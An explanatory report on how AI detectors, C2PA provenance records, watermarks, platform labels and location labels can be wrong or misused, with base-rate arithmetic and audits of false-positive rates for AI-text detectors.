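# When Provenance and Authenticity Labels Are Wrong, and How False Signals Are Used Against People

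## What authenticity signals claim, and the ways they can be wrong

An authenticity signal is any label, badge, score or signature offered as evidence of who or what made a piece of content, or where it came from. Platforms attach these signals to posts and accounts, schools and publishers get them from software that checks manuscripts, and readers look them up when they doubt a picture. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) reported giving Google's chatbot Gemini an AI-generated picture of a robot and then, in the same chat, a phone photograph of a human fact-checker. Gemini said the photograph carried the hidden mark that Google's AI tools leave in their pictures, although no AI tool had made it.

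The error occurred because Gemini repeated its result for the first file in a chat when checking the next one. When Schenk reversed the order and uploaded the real photograph first, Gemini found no mark in the AI-generated robot either. Google told him in mid-July 2026 that it had released a fix worldwide.

So one bug produced errors in both directions. A false AI verdict marks human-written or camera-made content as AI-made, which usually harms the writer or photographer, or whoever was relying on the picture as evidence. A false mark of authenticity presents fake content or an impostor's account as genuine, which harms the audience and anyone the fake depicts or the impostor imitates.

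### What each signal shows

A detector score comes from software that a developer has trained on examples of human-made and AI-made content. The software compares a new item with the patterns in those examples and returns a percentage ("85% human") or a yes or no. The score therefore measures resemblance and contains no record of how the particular essay or photograph was made. A score of "85% human" can be taken to mean that 85 of every 100 items with that score had human authors only if the developer has checked the scores against items like the one being tested. GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, warns that most online tools disclose too little about their development for users to judge the results. A real image can also resemble AI-made ones for innocent reasons. The head of the detection company ZeroGPT told NewsGuard, a firm that rates news sites, that resizing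 or compressing a real image can lead the software to flag it.

A platform AI label is a notice that a post contains AI-made or AI-edited material. The platform may base the label on the uploader's declaration, data inside the file or a detector, and errors in that source can make the label wrong. The label also tends to leave out how much the AI did, which could be anything from erasing one lamp-post to making the whole picture. In an early case reported in heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*, Meta's label appeared on real photographs but was missing from many AI images.

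Signed provenance relies on a record rather than a guess about the content. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching that record to a file, and the public name for the result is Content Credentials. The signed record is called the manifest. It can list the camera or program used, the date, the edits (including any by AI) and the party that signed it. It also holds a hash, a short string computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, computing the hash again gives a different string.

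*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how validation software checks such a file. The software looks for a signed manifest, tests whether the signature comes from a party with a valid certificate on a list of trusted signers, then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If all of these checks succeed, neither the file nor the manifest has changed since signing.

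That result is strong but narrow. A photographer who stages a scene and shoots it with a signing camera gets a valid manifest. C2PA (2025), the standards body, explains that Content Credentials show only whether provenance data is well-formed and free from tampering, not whether it is "true", and its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets the same limit. The record can also be incomplete, because someone may edit a file without updating its provenance, and a later signer may then add a new credential on top. As Young and colleagues put it, trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

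A watermark is a pattern hidden in content so that software can later identify its source. An encoder adds the pattern by changing the image, sound or text too slightly for a person to notice, and a matching decoder looks for those changes. Google's watermark, SynthID, had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content by the time Google added the check to Gemini. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the mark usually survives rescaling, recolouring and compression, though many alterations together may make it undetectable. Finding the mark is good evidence that the content passed through a particular company's AI tool, but it does not show whether the tool generated the content or only edited a small part of it.

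Failing to find a watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. According to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026), Google's public checking site recognises only material from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. An image that tests negative could still have come from any other image generator, or from one of these companies' tools if the watermark has worn away.

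Many people encounter the watermark only through a chatbot. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for SynthID and also uses "its own reasoning" to write its answer. The user gets a single reply and may have no way to tell which part came from the watermark decoder. Novak tested an entirely AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini answered that Grimace had been added but that the photograph of the two men was real, so it falsely authenticated part of a picture in which it had correctly detected AI. The Intercept (2026) ran the same kind of check three times on a picture the White House had posted on X, and the third answer contradicted the first.

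A verification badge on an account proves only what the platform checked before granting it, though users take it as proof of identity. The platform can change what it checks without changing how the badge looks. Twitter, now called X, once gave its blue check to notable accounts after confirming who ran them, but has since made the check part of a paid subscription.

A location label is a platform's statement of the country or region an account operates from. X introduced one in November 2025. According to help text quoted by Social Media Today, X infers the location from the account's aggregated IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The label is therefore an estimate of where the account connects to the internet, and does not establish the user's nationality or employer. Fortune (2025) pointed out that a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through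 a server elsewhere, can change the location shown. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that X had given too little information about its criteria for anyone to know how far to trust the label.

### Four ways for a signal to fail

It helps to keep the failures apart, since a more accurate detector cures only one of them.

A signal may be mistaken, as in Gemini's mix-up or when a VPN makes a location label wrong. Some cases are harder to classify. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector reported five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this. Their denials prove little, and Full Fact described the images only as "apparently real". But Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that the tool was at least partly at fault.

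People can misread an accurate signal. Suppose someone opens a genuine news photograph in editing software and uses generative AI to erase a trivial detail. The software signs the file with a manifest that correctly states that an AI tool modified part of the image. If a website shortens this to "AI-generated or modified", people who want to discredit the photograph can use the label to dismiss all of it. Young and colleagues, who give this example, call it a reversal attack, meaning a manipulation that makes real content appear AI-made or AI-made content appear real. They propose showing readers a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, so that they can judge whether the edit matters.

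They describe a variant that leaves the original file unchanged. The attacker uses an image generator to make a near copy of a real photograph, then runs the copy through a detector, which correctly identifies it as synthetic. The attacker then presents that result as evidence against the original's authenticity.

Forgery is a separate problem, in which someone puts a signal on content it does not belong to. Anyone can paste a visible "AI" logo onto a picture. Many cameras write the date and place into a file without signing them, so these are also easy to change, and an attacker can alter the date to pass off a photograph of today's events as an old one. Hidden watermarks and signed manifests are harder to fake. Forging a manifest, for instance, may require stealing a signing certificate.

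Finally, the signal may be missing, and people may treat its absence as proof. They conclude that a picture is real because it has no watermark, or fake because it has no manifest. Absence is weak evidence for either conclusion. An image from an open-source generator may never have had a watermark. Most genuine files have no manifest, because many devices do not write one, some social media sites strip it during upload, and screenshots do not preserve it.

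Young and colleagues expect people to grow more suspicious of unsigned content as Content Credentials become common. They single out recordings of atrocities by ordinary citizens, who may not have access to signing tools. Anyone shown in such a recording can then point to the missing credentials and call it fake. This is one form of the liar's dividend, the benefit of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake because people know that fakes exist.

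### Error rates and base rates

Even a detector that nobody attacks or misreads will make some mistakes, which researchers usually describe with two rates. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the detector wrongly marks as AI-made, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-made items that it misses. The detection rate is 100% minus the false negative rate.

A teacher who wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote a flagged essay needs the base rate as well as these two rates. The base rate is the share of all the items checked that really are AI-made.

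Write s for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and p for the base rate. Out of all the essays, a share p are AI-written and the detector catches s of those, which gives sp correct flags. The remaining share, 1 − p, are human-written and the detector flags f of those, which gives f(1 − p) wrong flags. The chance that a flagged essay is really AI-written is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

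sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a detector with s = 90% and f = 1% checks 10,000 essays. These are round numbers for illustration, and measured rates for real detectors vary widely. If 10% of the essays are AI-written, the detector catches 900 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays. If only 1% are AI-written, it catches 90 of 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human essays, so most of its flags are wrong even though s and f are the same.

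| Share of essays that are AI-written | Correct flags | Wrong flags | AI essays missed | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 10 | 48% |

This happens because the 1% applies to the human essays, and when cheating is rare nearly all the essays are human. The human essays flagged by mistake can then easily outnumber the AI-written essays the detector catches. With this detector, the two groups are the same size when about one essay in 91 is AI-written. Below that, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right. In a school where nobody used AI, the detector would still falsely flag 100 essays.

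The last column shows how far a teacher can trust a flag, while the number of wrong flags is how many innocent people the school is about to question. These two quantities are easy to confuse. At a base rate of 10%, 91% of flags are correct, but 90 essays are still wrongly flagged.

Repeated checking raises a student's risk of being falsely flagged. A student who honestly writes 20 essays, each with an independent 1% risk of a false flag, has about an 18% chance of at least one. The risks may not be independent, though. If something about a student's style triggers the detector, the false flags will be concentrated on fewer students, who will be flagged repeatedly.

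The same arithmetic applies outside schools. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that the platform's location label would be 99.99% accurate after an update. Fortune noted that nobody could independently verify that figure. Even if it is correct, 10,000 of every 100 million accounts would have the wrong label.

In the formula, p is hard to estimate because a school seldom knows how many of its students used AI, and the right value for one essay depends on what else the teacher knows about it. Suppose a student can produce dated drafts and discuss the argument sensibly, and the teacher therefore puts the chance of AI authorship at one in a thousand before considering the detector's result. A flag from the detector above raises that chance to about 8%. If there were no drafts and the student's style had suddenly changed, the starting chance would be higher, and the chance after the same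 flag would be much higher.

An unflagged essay needs similar care. When half the essays are AI-written, about 9% of those the detector passes are AI-written too, and "no AI detected" falsely marks them as authentic. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but Young and colleagues argue that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining errors can do more damage.

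## Three views on how far these signals should be relied on

The three views differ on what to do with a protest photograph that has no manifest and that a detector scores as 70% likely to be AI-made. On the verified-provenance view, a public tool should show nothing, because neither the missing manifest nor the score is reliable enough to show the public. On the stated-error view, a platform may label the photograph if it knows how often the detector is wrong at that score and will correct its mistakes. On the lead-only view, the score is a reason to find the photographer, and nobody should draw a conclusion about the picture until someone has.

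### Showing the public only verified results

The main statement of the verified-provenance view is the Microsoft study by Young and colleagues, including the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. They recommend that the makers of public checking tools "consider displaying only high-confidence results".

To work out which results deserve that confidence, they imagined an AI-made file with three protections: a signed manifest, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a picture's general appearance and keeps in a database, so that slightly altered copies still match. They then listed what a checker might find after various attacks and errors. The manifest might be missing, for example, while the watermark is still readable and points to a record that does not fit the file. They found 60 combinations, of which 20 justified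 high confidence. (That does not mean that a third of all files would pass, since some combinations are much more common than others.)

All 20 fit one of two situations. In the first, the file has a valid manifest and the hashes match. In the second, someone has stripped the manifest, but the checker uses the watermark to find a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file. A fingerprint match is never enough, because two different pictures can share a fingerprint.

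This standard is strict. If a social media site compressed a photograph on upload, the photograph would no longer match its hash. It would then fail the test even if its watermark survived, unless the site signed the new version. Young and colleagues accept that most files will produce no high-confidence result until many more people use Content Credentials. Until then, they would let forensic investigators see the weaker signals.

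They show the public so little because weak results invite reversal attacks. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young gives the example of a genuine photograph of a stadium crowd. An away supporter could use AI to change one person in the corner, then cite the resulting AI label to claim that all the home fans are fake. She says of the tools in general that "we don't want them to backfire from being misunderstood or improperly used".

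Signing also gives a photographer accused of faking a picture a way to show that it is real, whereas detectors look for fakes. Young and colleagues think that only a digital signature on the original file gives dependable protection against that accusation. They call the priority "certifying reality itself".

C2PA argues, in part, that its system is built on old, well-tested technology. Manifests rely on X.509 certificates, the kind of digital identity document that browsers use to check websites. C2PA (2025) has added its own list of trusted signers and a conformance programme. Companies that want their products on its public approved list must sign a legal agreement and show that they meet its security requirements. The certificate also records the product's security level, so a checking tool could treat a signature from a well-protected device differently from one from a less secure device.

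One intended user in C2PA's explainer is a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest. An organisation removes the defender's identity with editing software that keeps the credential up to date, and the intact record improves the chance that a court will admit the footage. But C2PA calls Content Credentials "not a cure-all for misinformation".

For now, the best guarantee covers AI images from large companies, where people need it least. Disputes about war and protest usually concern pictures from somebody's camera. Young and colleagues worked out their 20 good combinations for a file that a company generates and signs in its own secure data centre. On an ordinary computer, the owner can alter the signing program. A conventional offline camera has similar weaknesses, and Young and colleagues conclude that it cannot support high-confidence results without secure hardware.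 Phones are easier to protect because Android and iOS can detect tampering with the device.

### Acting on imperfect signals at a known error rate

The stated-error view starts from the fact that an institution that waits for certainty also makes mistakes, because it lets through AI-written essays, reviews and papers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, point to the problems that arise when a reader explicitly wants a person's own work and the writer has an AI do it. People with long experience of AI text can often spot it, but they cannot read every submission. If software has to do the sorting, the institution should decide beforehand which kind of mistake it considers worse. Jabarian and Imas propose that it set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, and adjust the detector's cutoff score to stay under it.

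The right cap on false flags depends on the use. Jabarian and Imas advise a low one for education, which would let more AI-written essays through but make the detector unlikely to flag a student who used a grammar checker. A shopping site with a flood of fake reviews might reasonably accept more false flags. The proposal is attractive because every detector has a cutoff, and an institution that does not choose one leaves the choice to the vendor. The vendors whose detectors Jabarian and Imas tested did not disclose their cutoffs.

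There is little reason to trust a detector's stated success rate if nobody outside the company can check it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, Jabarian says that when vendors advertise 99% success, "you have no way to know it" without running a benchmark. He and Imas want routine public audits, modeled on bank stress tests. They do not expect their own results to last, because AI models, detectors and the "humanizer" programs that disguise AI text all keep changing.

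At least one large institution already works this way. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS announced it was rejecting 18% of the submissions to its position-paper track without review. The detector Pangram had classed those papers as fully AI-generated. Pangram's own audits put its false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000. If that holds for academic papers, 10,000 human-written submissions would lead to about one wrongful rejection, compared with 100 at a rate of 1%. Many people who would accept the policy at the lower rate would reject it at the higher one, so it matters a great deal who measured the rate and on what kind of writing.

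The argument for labelling by platforms is that it does less damage than removal, since a wrongly labelled post stays up. Meta announced that it would put "made with AI" on a wider range of posts when it found AI indicators in a file or when the uploader declared AI use. It would still remove posts that broke its other rules. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, welcomed the change in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy* as giving people "greater context and transparency" while preserving freedom of expression. But photographers whose real pictures received Meta's label were still harmed, because it gave viewers a reason to doubt their work.

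X makes a similar trade-off with its location label. The Week's *X update unveils foreign MAGA boosters* quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, as writing that people reading a post "should be able to verify its authenticity", including the account's country. The benefits appeared within days. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) describes an account with the American flag in its name and more than 50,000 followers that was apparently based in Nigeria, and another, called @American, that was apparently in Pakistan. Fortune reported that some of the exposed accounts had been leading spreaders of misleading claims, such as that Democrats bribed the moderators of a 2024 presidential debate. Bier conceded that the label had "rough edges" and promised to update wrong details. X also lets users show a region instead of a country, which it offers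 to protect people in places where freedom of speech is limited.

That bargain depends on an error rate that outsiders can test. X has promised corrections but has not provided such a rate. *'Based in Russia'* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives Bier's accuracy figure as "nearly 99.9%", while Fortune gives it as 99.99%, which would mean a tenth as many wrong labels. Philipp Darius, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that X should restore researchers' access to its data and include the locations.

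### Treating a signal as a lead

Many universities have concluded that a detector score alone cannot justify punishing a student, however low the detector's error rate. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* tells teachers that the detector sold by Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checks, gives "information, not an indictment". Turnitin largely agrees, and Mount Royal University's *Advisory* quotes its warning that a score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student".

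Mount Royal, in Canada, decides misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so a charge must be more likely true than not. It argues that a detector score cannot meet that standard. Base rates strengthen this argument, because the same flag can meet the standard where AI use is common but not where it is rare. A disciplinary panel seldom knows how common AI use is among the students it judges, and it knows even less about the false positive rate for students who write like the accused.

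Other universities have switched the software off. Vanderbilt University (2023) disabled Turnitin's detector after several months of testing it and meeting with the company. The University of Cape Town followed in 2025, and its deputy vice-chancellor called such tools "widely considered to be unreliable", according to the Cape Times (2025). Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) lists six other American universities that had already barred the detector from misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State. According to Nova News, the University of the Free State in South Africa said it would rely instead on "academic judgement" and changes to assessment.

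Switching a detector off goes further than treating its results as a lead, because teachers then have no results to follow up. Teachers at Washington State University lost their detector in the middle of a semester, and some objected. The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) records the complaint that only some programmes can replace essays with in-person assessment.

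People who doubt an image commonly try another detection tool, but this often doesn't resolve the doubt. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 45 real and edited pictures through five detectors. On 35 of the pictures, at least one detector disagreed with the rest. They suggest human verification that considers a picture's origin and context as well as a detector's score. The head of ZeroGPT, one of the companies they tested, gave them similar advice, which was to combine a detector's output with reverse image searches, publication history and checks on the source.

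WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with people who film abuses, also worries that many people who quote a detector in a conflict have already made up their minds. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) describe fabricated "heatmaps" that an X user offered as proof that real photographs of a strike in Tehran were AI-made. The heatmaps, they write, "needed only to confirm what audiences already suspected". Better evidence came from a second photographer, who had recorded the same scene seconds later from a different position.

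Investigators can use location labels in the same way. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, points out that X's panel also shows how often an account has changed its name and which country's app store it uses. If an account's owner claims to be in St Petersburg, but the account appears to connect from the United Arab Emirates and has changed its name ten times, it deserves a closer look, though the owner may still be a Russian using a VPN.

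The weakness of the lead-only view is that somebody has to follow up each lead, and anlen and Alimardani themselves report that fake war imagery is arriving faster than professional newsrooms can check it. If only an investigation can settle a case, most cases will stay unsettled. That may be tolerable for a student, who should keep the benefit of the doubt, but it is less tolerable for a picture that millions of people will see before anyone starts checking it.

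### People who cannot attach provenance

One objection to relying on signed content is that it leaves many people out. WITNESS (2025), in *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide*, argues that a large share of online material will never have traceable provenance. Millions of people use open-source AI tools that don't have to mark their output, and photographs and videos that predate the technology are unsigned. Some people also have good reason to refuse to sign, because an authoritarian government could extract device identifiers from a file or require personal details in the manifest by law. WITNESS therefore wants provenance to record how content was made rather than who made it. Its later *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines the dangers to journalists and human rights defenders in more detail.

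WITNESS fears that editors will trust one journalist's picture over another's because only one of them had the right camera, or that a court will throw out evidence of an atrocity because it lacks a signature. A dissident might have to choose between staying safe and being visible on a platform that demands provenance. WITNESS treats provenance as one marker of authenticity "among others" and says that content without it "should not be automatically discredited or undermined".

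C2PA partly shares the aim. Its explainer's answer to whether readers should distrust media without Content Credentials is "Maybe." C2PA also says that it does not intend to create a "two-tier media ecosystem", and that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has credentials.

Good intentions may not prevent suspicion of unsigned pictures, because a missing manifest becomes stronger evidence of fakery as more people sign. Suppose that half the disputed pictures on a news site are genuine and that no fake has a valid manifest. If photographers sign 2% of the genuine pictures, an unsigned picture has a 49% chance of being genuine. If they sign 80%, the chance falls to 17%. These figures are invented, but any increase in signing would lower the chance. A reader who grows more suspicious of unsigned pictures is then right on average, even though some of those pictures are genuine.

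A reader can still be badly wrong about a particular video. If a bystander's phone cannot sign videos, hers will have no manifest whether it is real or fake, so the missing manifest is not evidence either way. To treat her fairly, the reader has to know that her phone could not sign, and a feed of reposted clips rarely shows that.

Young and colleagues cite WITNESS on this point and recommend making secure signing available to people with poor internet access. They also suggest that, if suspicion of unsigned material grows, public tools might start to show "provenance cannot be asserted". Readers would then know that the check was inconclusive, though a sceptic could easily quote the message as a failure.

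### Where the three camps overlap

These positions are closer than the arguments suggest, and some people have worked on more than one of them. WITNESS co-wrote the founding paper of a provenance project led by Adobe, Twitter and the New York Times, with Microsoft in the working group, according to its *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020). It still takes part in setting the standards, according to a 2025 session plan for the Internet Governance Forum. After documenting the misuse of forensic tools in Iran, anlen and Alimardani ask photo agencies to adopt content credentials.

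Young and colleagues would give investigators the weak signals that they would hide from the public, which is the lead-only view applied to experts. They also want better benchmarks for detectors, much as Jabarian and Imas want audits. Hardly anyone in these debates thinks a valid manifest means that a picture's message is true. The disagreement is over what an ordinary reader or a busy administrator should see and do when no expert is available.

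### The four questions that divide them

Which view someone takes will largely depend on whether they think developers can make errors rare enough for a given use, whether anyone can forge or invert the signal, whether readers understand it, and whether a wronged person can get a correction. The answers may differ from one signal to the next.

The acceptable error rate depends largely on the consequence. A rate that is low enough for ranking product reviews may be far too high for expelling students. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own image detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on undoctored pictures from known AI generators. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors fell below 70% precision on hard test sets, so over 30% of the flags were wrong. Measured error rates as low as Pangram's would support the stated-error view if they held for the people and the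 kind of material being checked.

Forgery needs separate consideration because error rates measured on ordinary files do not predict how often a signal will be wrong when someone is trying to make it fail. In Microsoft's experiments, attackers who could see only a detector's outputs fooled it 41% of the time. Training the detector on doctored images cut this to 2% for the kinds of attack used in training, but new attacks will follow. Signatures are much harder to fake, which is the best argument for verified provenance. But Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to get round signatures, watermarks and fingerprints.

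Even an accurate, unforgeable signal fails if people misunderstand it. C2PA's explainer describes a badge that marks a file and its provenance as "authentic and intact". In C2PA's glossary, authenticity means only that software can verify that nobody has tampered with certain facts about the file. Few people who see the badge will have read the glossary, and some will conclude that the event in the picture happened as described. Young and colleagues did not study how readers respond, leaving that to later work, so their case for showing only high-confidence results rests on an untested assumption about how the public will interpret them.

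Correction matters most under the stated-error view, because people who hold it accept in advance that mistakes will harm some people. A cap of 0.5% still allows a university to flag 50 of every 10,000 honest essays. The cap itself gives those students no way to answer the accusation, though they can at least produce drafts and ask for a hearing. A photographer has to persuade strangers who have already shared the accusation, and in the cases that anlen and Alimardani documented, the corrections came later than the accusations and reached fewer people.

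## How often AI-text detectors accuse human writers

A university may be able to keep false flags below a 0.5% cap, depending on which detector it buys and whose essays it checks. Researchers have measured false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and in one case the rates spanned that full range on a single set of documents. The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on published prose. Researchers have less evidence about students' writing, and even less about drafts that students write themselves and tidy up with AI.

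### How the software reaches a verdict

One kind of detector scores how predictable the wording is. It runs the text through a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The usual summary of these probabilities is called perplexity. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

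If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20; at 1 in 5, it is 5. AI systems tend to choose likely words, so their text usually scores low, and the detector flags text that scores below a cutoff. Some detectors also use burstiness, which is how much the perplexity varies across the text. According to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the first version of GPTZero (a different product from ZeroGPT) combined the two measures.

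People can write predictably too, which puts them at risk of being falsely flagged. Someone writing in a second language often has a smaller vocabulary and fewer sentence patterns to draw on, and the words they know best are usually common ones. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), a case study, adds that second-language academic prose has recurrent features that make it more predictable still. Plain English by a native speaker carries the same risk, as does any famous document that the language model saw in training, such as the Declaration of Independence.

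The other main design is a classifier, which learns to tell human from AI text by training on many examples of both. Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram's developer, say they collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier to build theirs. For each document they used in training, they had an AI write a "mirror" on the same topic and at about the same length, so that the classifier could not rely on topic or length to tell the two apart.

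After a first round of training, Emi and Spero ran the classifier over the whole pool of human documents to find the ones it wrongly flagged. They added a sample of these mistakes to the training set, along with a new AI mirror of each, and retrained the classifier. They repeated this until it stopped improving. This technique, called hard negative mining, concentrates the training on human writing that most resembles AI writing. On documents they had kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

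Only 23,000 of the 28 million documents, less than 0.1%, were student writing. That was too few for the mining rounds, and Emi and Spero concede there is probably room for improvement on student writing.

GPTZero has since changed its design. The company's paper, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes a classifier trained on labelled human and AI text, though Epoch AI, a research group, still describes the detector as relying on perplexity and burstiness. The company also uses verdicts that users dispute to decide what training data to gather next.

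A detector trained as a classifier can still mistake predictable human prose for AI text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that training mostly strengthens a measure of typical wording already present in the underlying language model. In its tests, a leading detector rated the median formal human essay as far more likely to be AI-made than AI text generated at a setting that favours unusual words. If the paper is right, the people a classifier wrongly flags will tend to be careful, conventional writers. How many it flags still depends on the training data and the cutoff score.

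### The TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

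Liang and colleagues suspected that predictable wording was to blame, since the 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate dropped to 12%. When they had it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose to 57%. Pangram's Bradley Emi objects in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (2025) that they still counted the essays as human after an AI had rewritten parts of them. That is a fair complaint about the 12% figure, but the experiment still supports their explanation, because the AI's wording made the detectors less likely to flag the TOEFL essays.

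The 61% figure is a poor guide to detectors sold today. Most of the seven detectors tested ran on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The sample was small, and the two groups of writers differed in age and assignment as well as first language.

Two companies that sell detectors have since re-tested the same 91 essays. GPTZero reported in October 2023 that an updated version flagged one essay (1.1%) and marked another 6.6% as "possible AI content". Emi and Spero count both groups as errors, which gives 7.7%, and report that Pangram flagged none.

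A perfect score on 91 essays is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a detector that wrongly flags 3% of human-written essays would still achieve it about once in 16 attempts. The essays have also been public since 2023, so any developer could have trained on them. Pangram says it kept them out of its training data, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

Emi therefore ran Pangram on 25,021 texts by English learners, including the original 91. It wrongly flagged eight of them, or 0.032%. He says this is not significantly higher than Pangram's general rate of 0.01%, but the difference does seem significant. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of that size would produce two or three false flags on average, and eight or more less than 1% of the time. Still, 0.032% is far below Liang and colleagues' 61%.

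Emi reports that, among texts of at least 300 words, Turnitin's detector wrongly flags 1.4% of those by second-language writers and 1.3% of those by native writers, so the gap between the groups is almost gone.

### Two audits of published prose

Vendors' comparisons are weaker evidence because the vendors have a financial interest in the results. Pangram's 2024 benchmark ranked Pangram first, and in GPTZero's 2026 benchmark, GPTZero beat or matched every rival. Jabarian and Imas, who report no financial interest, ran one of the larger outside comparisons in 2025. They tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and a free one based on the language model RoBERTa. Their human-written sample was 1,992 passages from before 2020, in six genres.

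| Genre | Passages | Average words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 53% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |
| News articles | 300 | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Blog posts | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |

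The commercial detectors had their highest false positive rates on the shortest genres. On about 160 passages of under 50 words, Pangram's rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's reached 3.3%, though with so few passages these rates reflect only a handful of errors. Originality.ai did not return scores for some of the passages.

These rates may make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoff for each detector and genre that best separated human from AI passages in their own sample. Teachers have no such sample for choosing a cutoff. But when Jabarian and Imas used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 for every detector and genre, Pangram flagged no human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, and GPTZero flagged 0.7%, while RoBERTa flagged 95%.

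Detectors are hard to compare when each has its own scale and its own balance between false positives and missed AI text. With a policy cap, the tester can set every detector's cutoff to give the same false positive rate on a sample of human text, then compare how much AI text each one catches. The next table gives the share of AI text missed at two caps, with the range across the four AI models that wrote it.

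| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |

GPTZero caught nearly all AI text when its false positive rate was capped at 1%, but none when the cap was 0.5%. Its false positive rate was 0.7% whether the cutoff was 0.1 or 0.9, which suggests that it gave the wrongly flagged human passages extremely high scores. If so, no cutoff could exclude those passages without also excluding the AI text. A university with a 0.5% cap could not have used this version of GPTZero, even though its false positive rate was only 0.2 percentage points over the limit.

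Epoch AI later tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026, at their default settings. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages.

That is a false positive rate of 10% on fiction, about 40 times the rate Jabarian and Imas found for Originality.ai on novels. The two audits used different detector versions, cutoffs and kinds of fiction (old novels in one, mostly short stories in the other), and any of these differences could explain the gap.

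A detector that flags none of 495 human-written passages could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is f and the passages are independent, the chance of seeing no false flags is (1 − f)^495, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.6%. That limit is slightly above a cap of 0.5%. The real uncertainty is greater, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author. In the extreme case where a detector flags either all five of an author's passages or none, there are only 99 independent results and the limit rises to about 3%.

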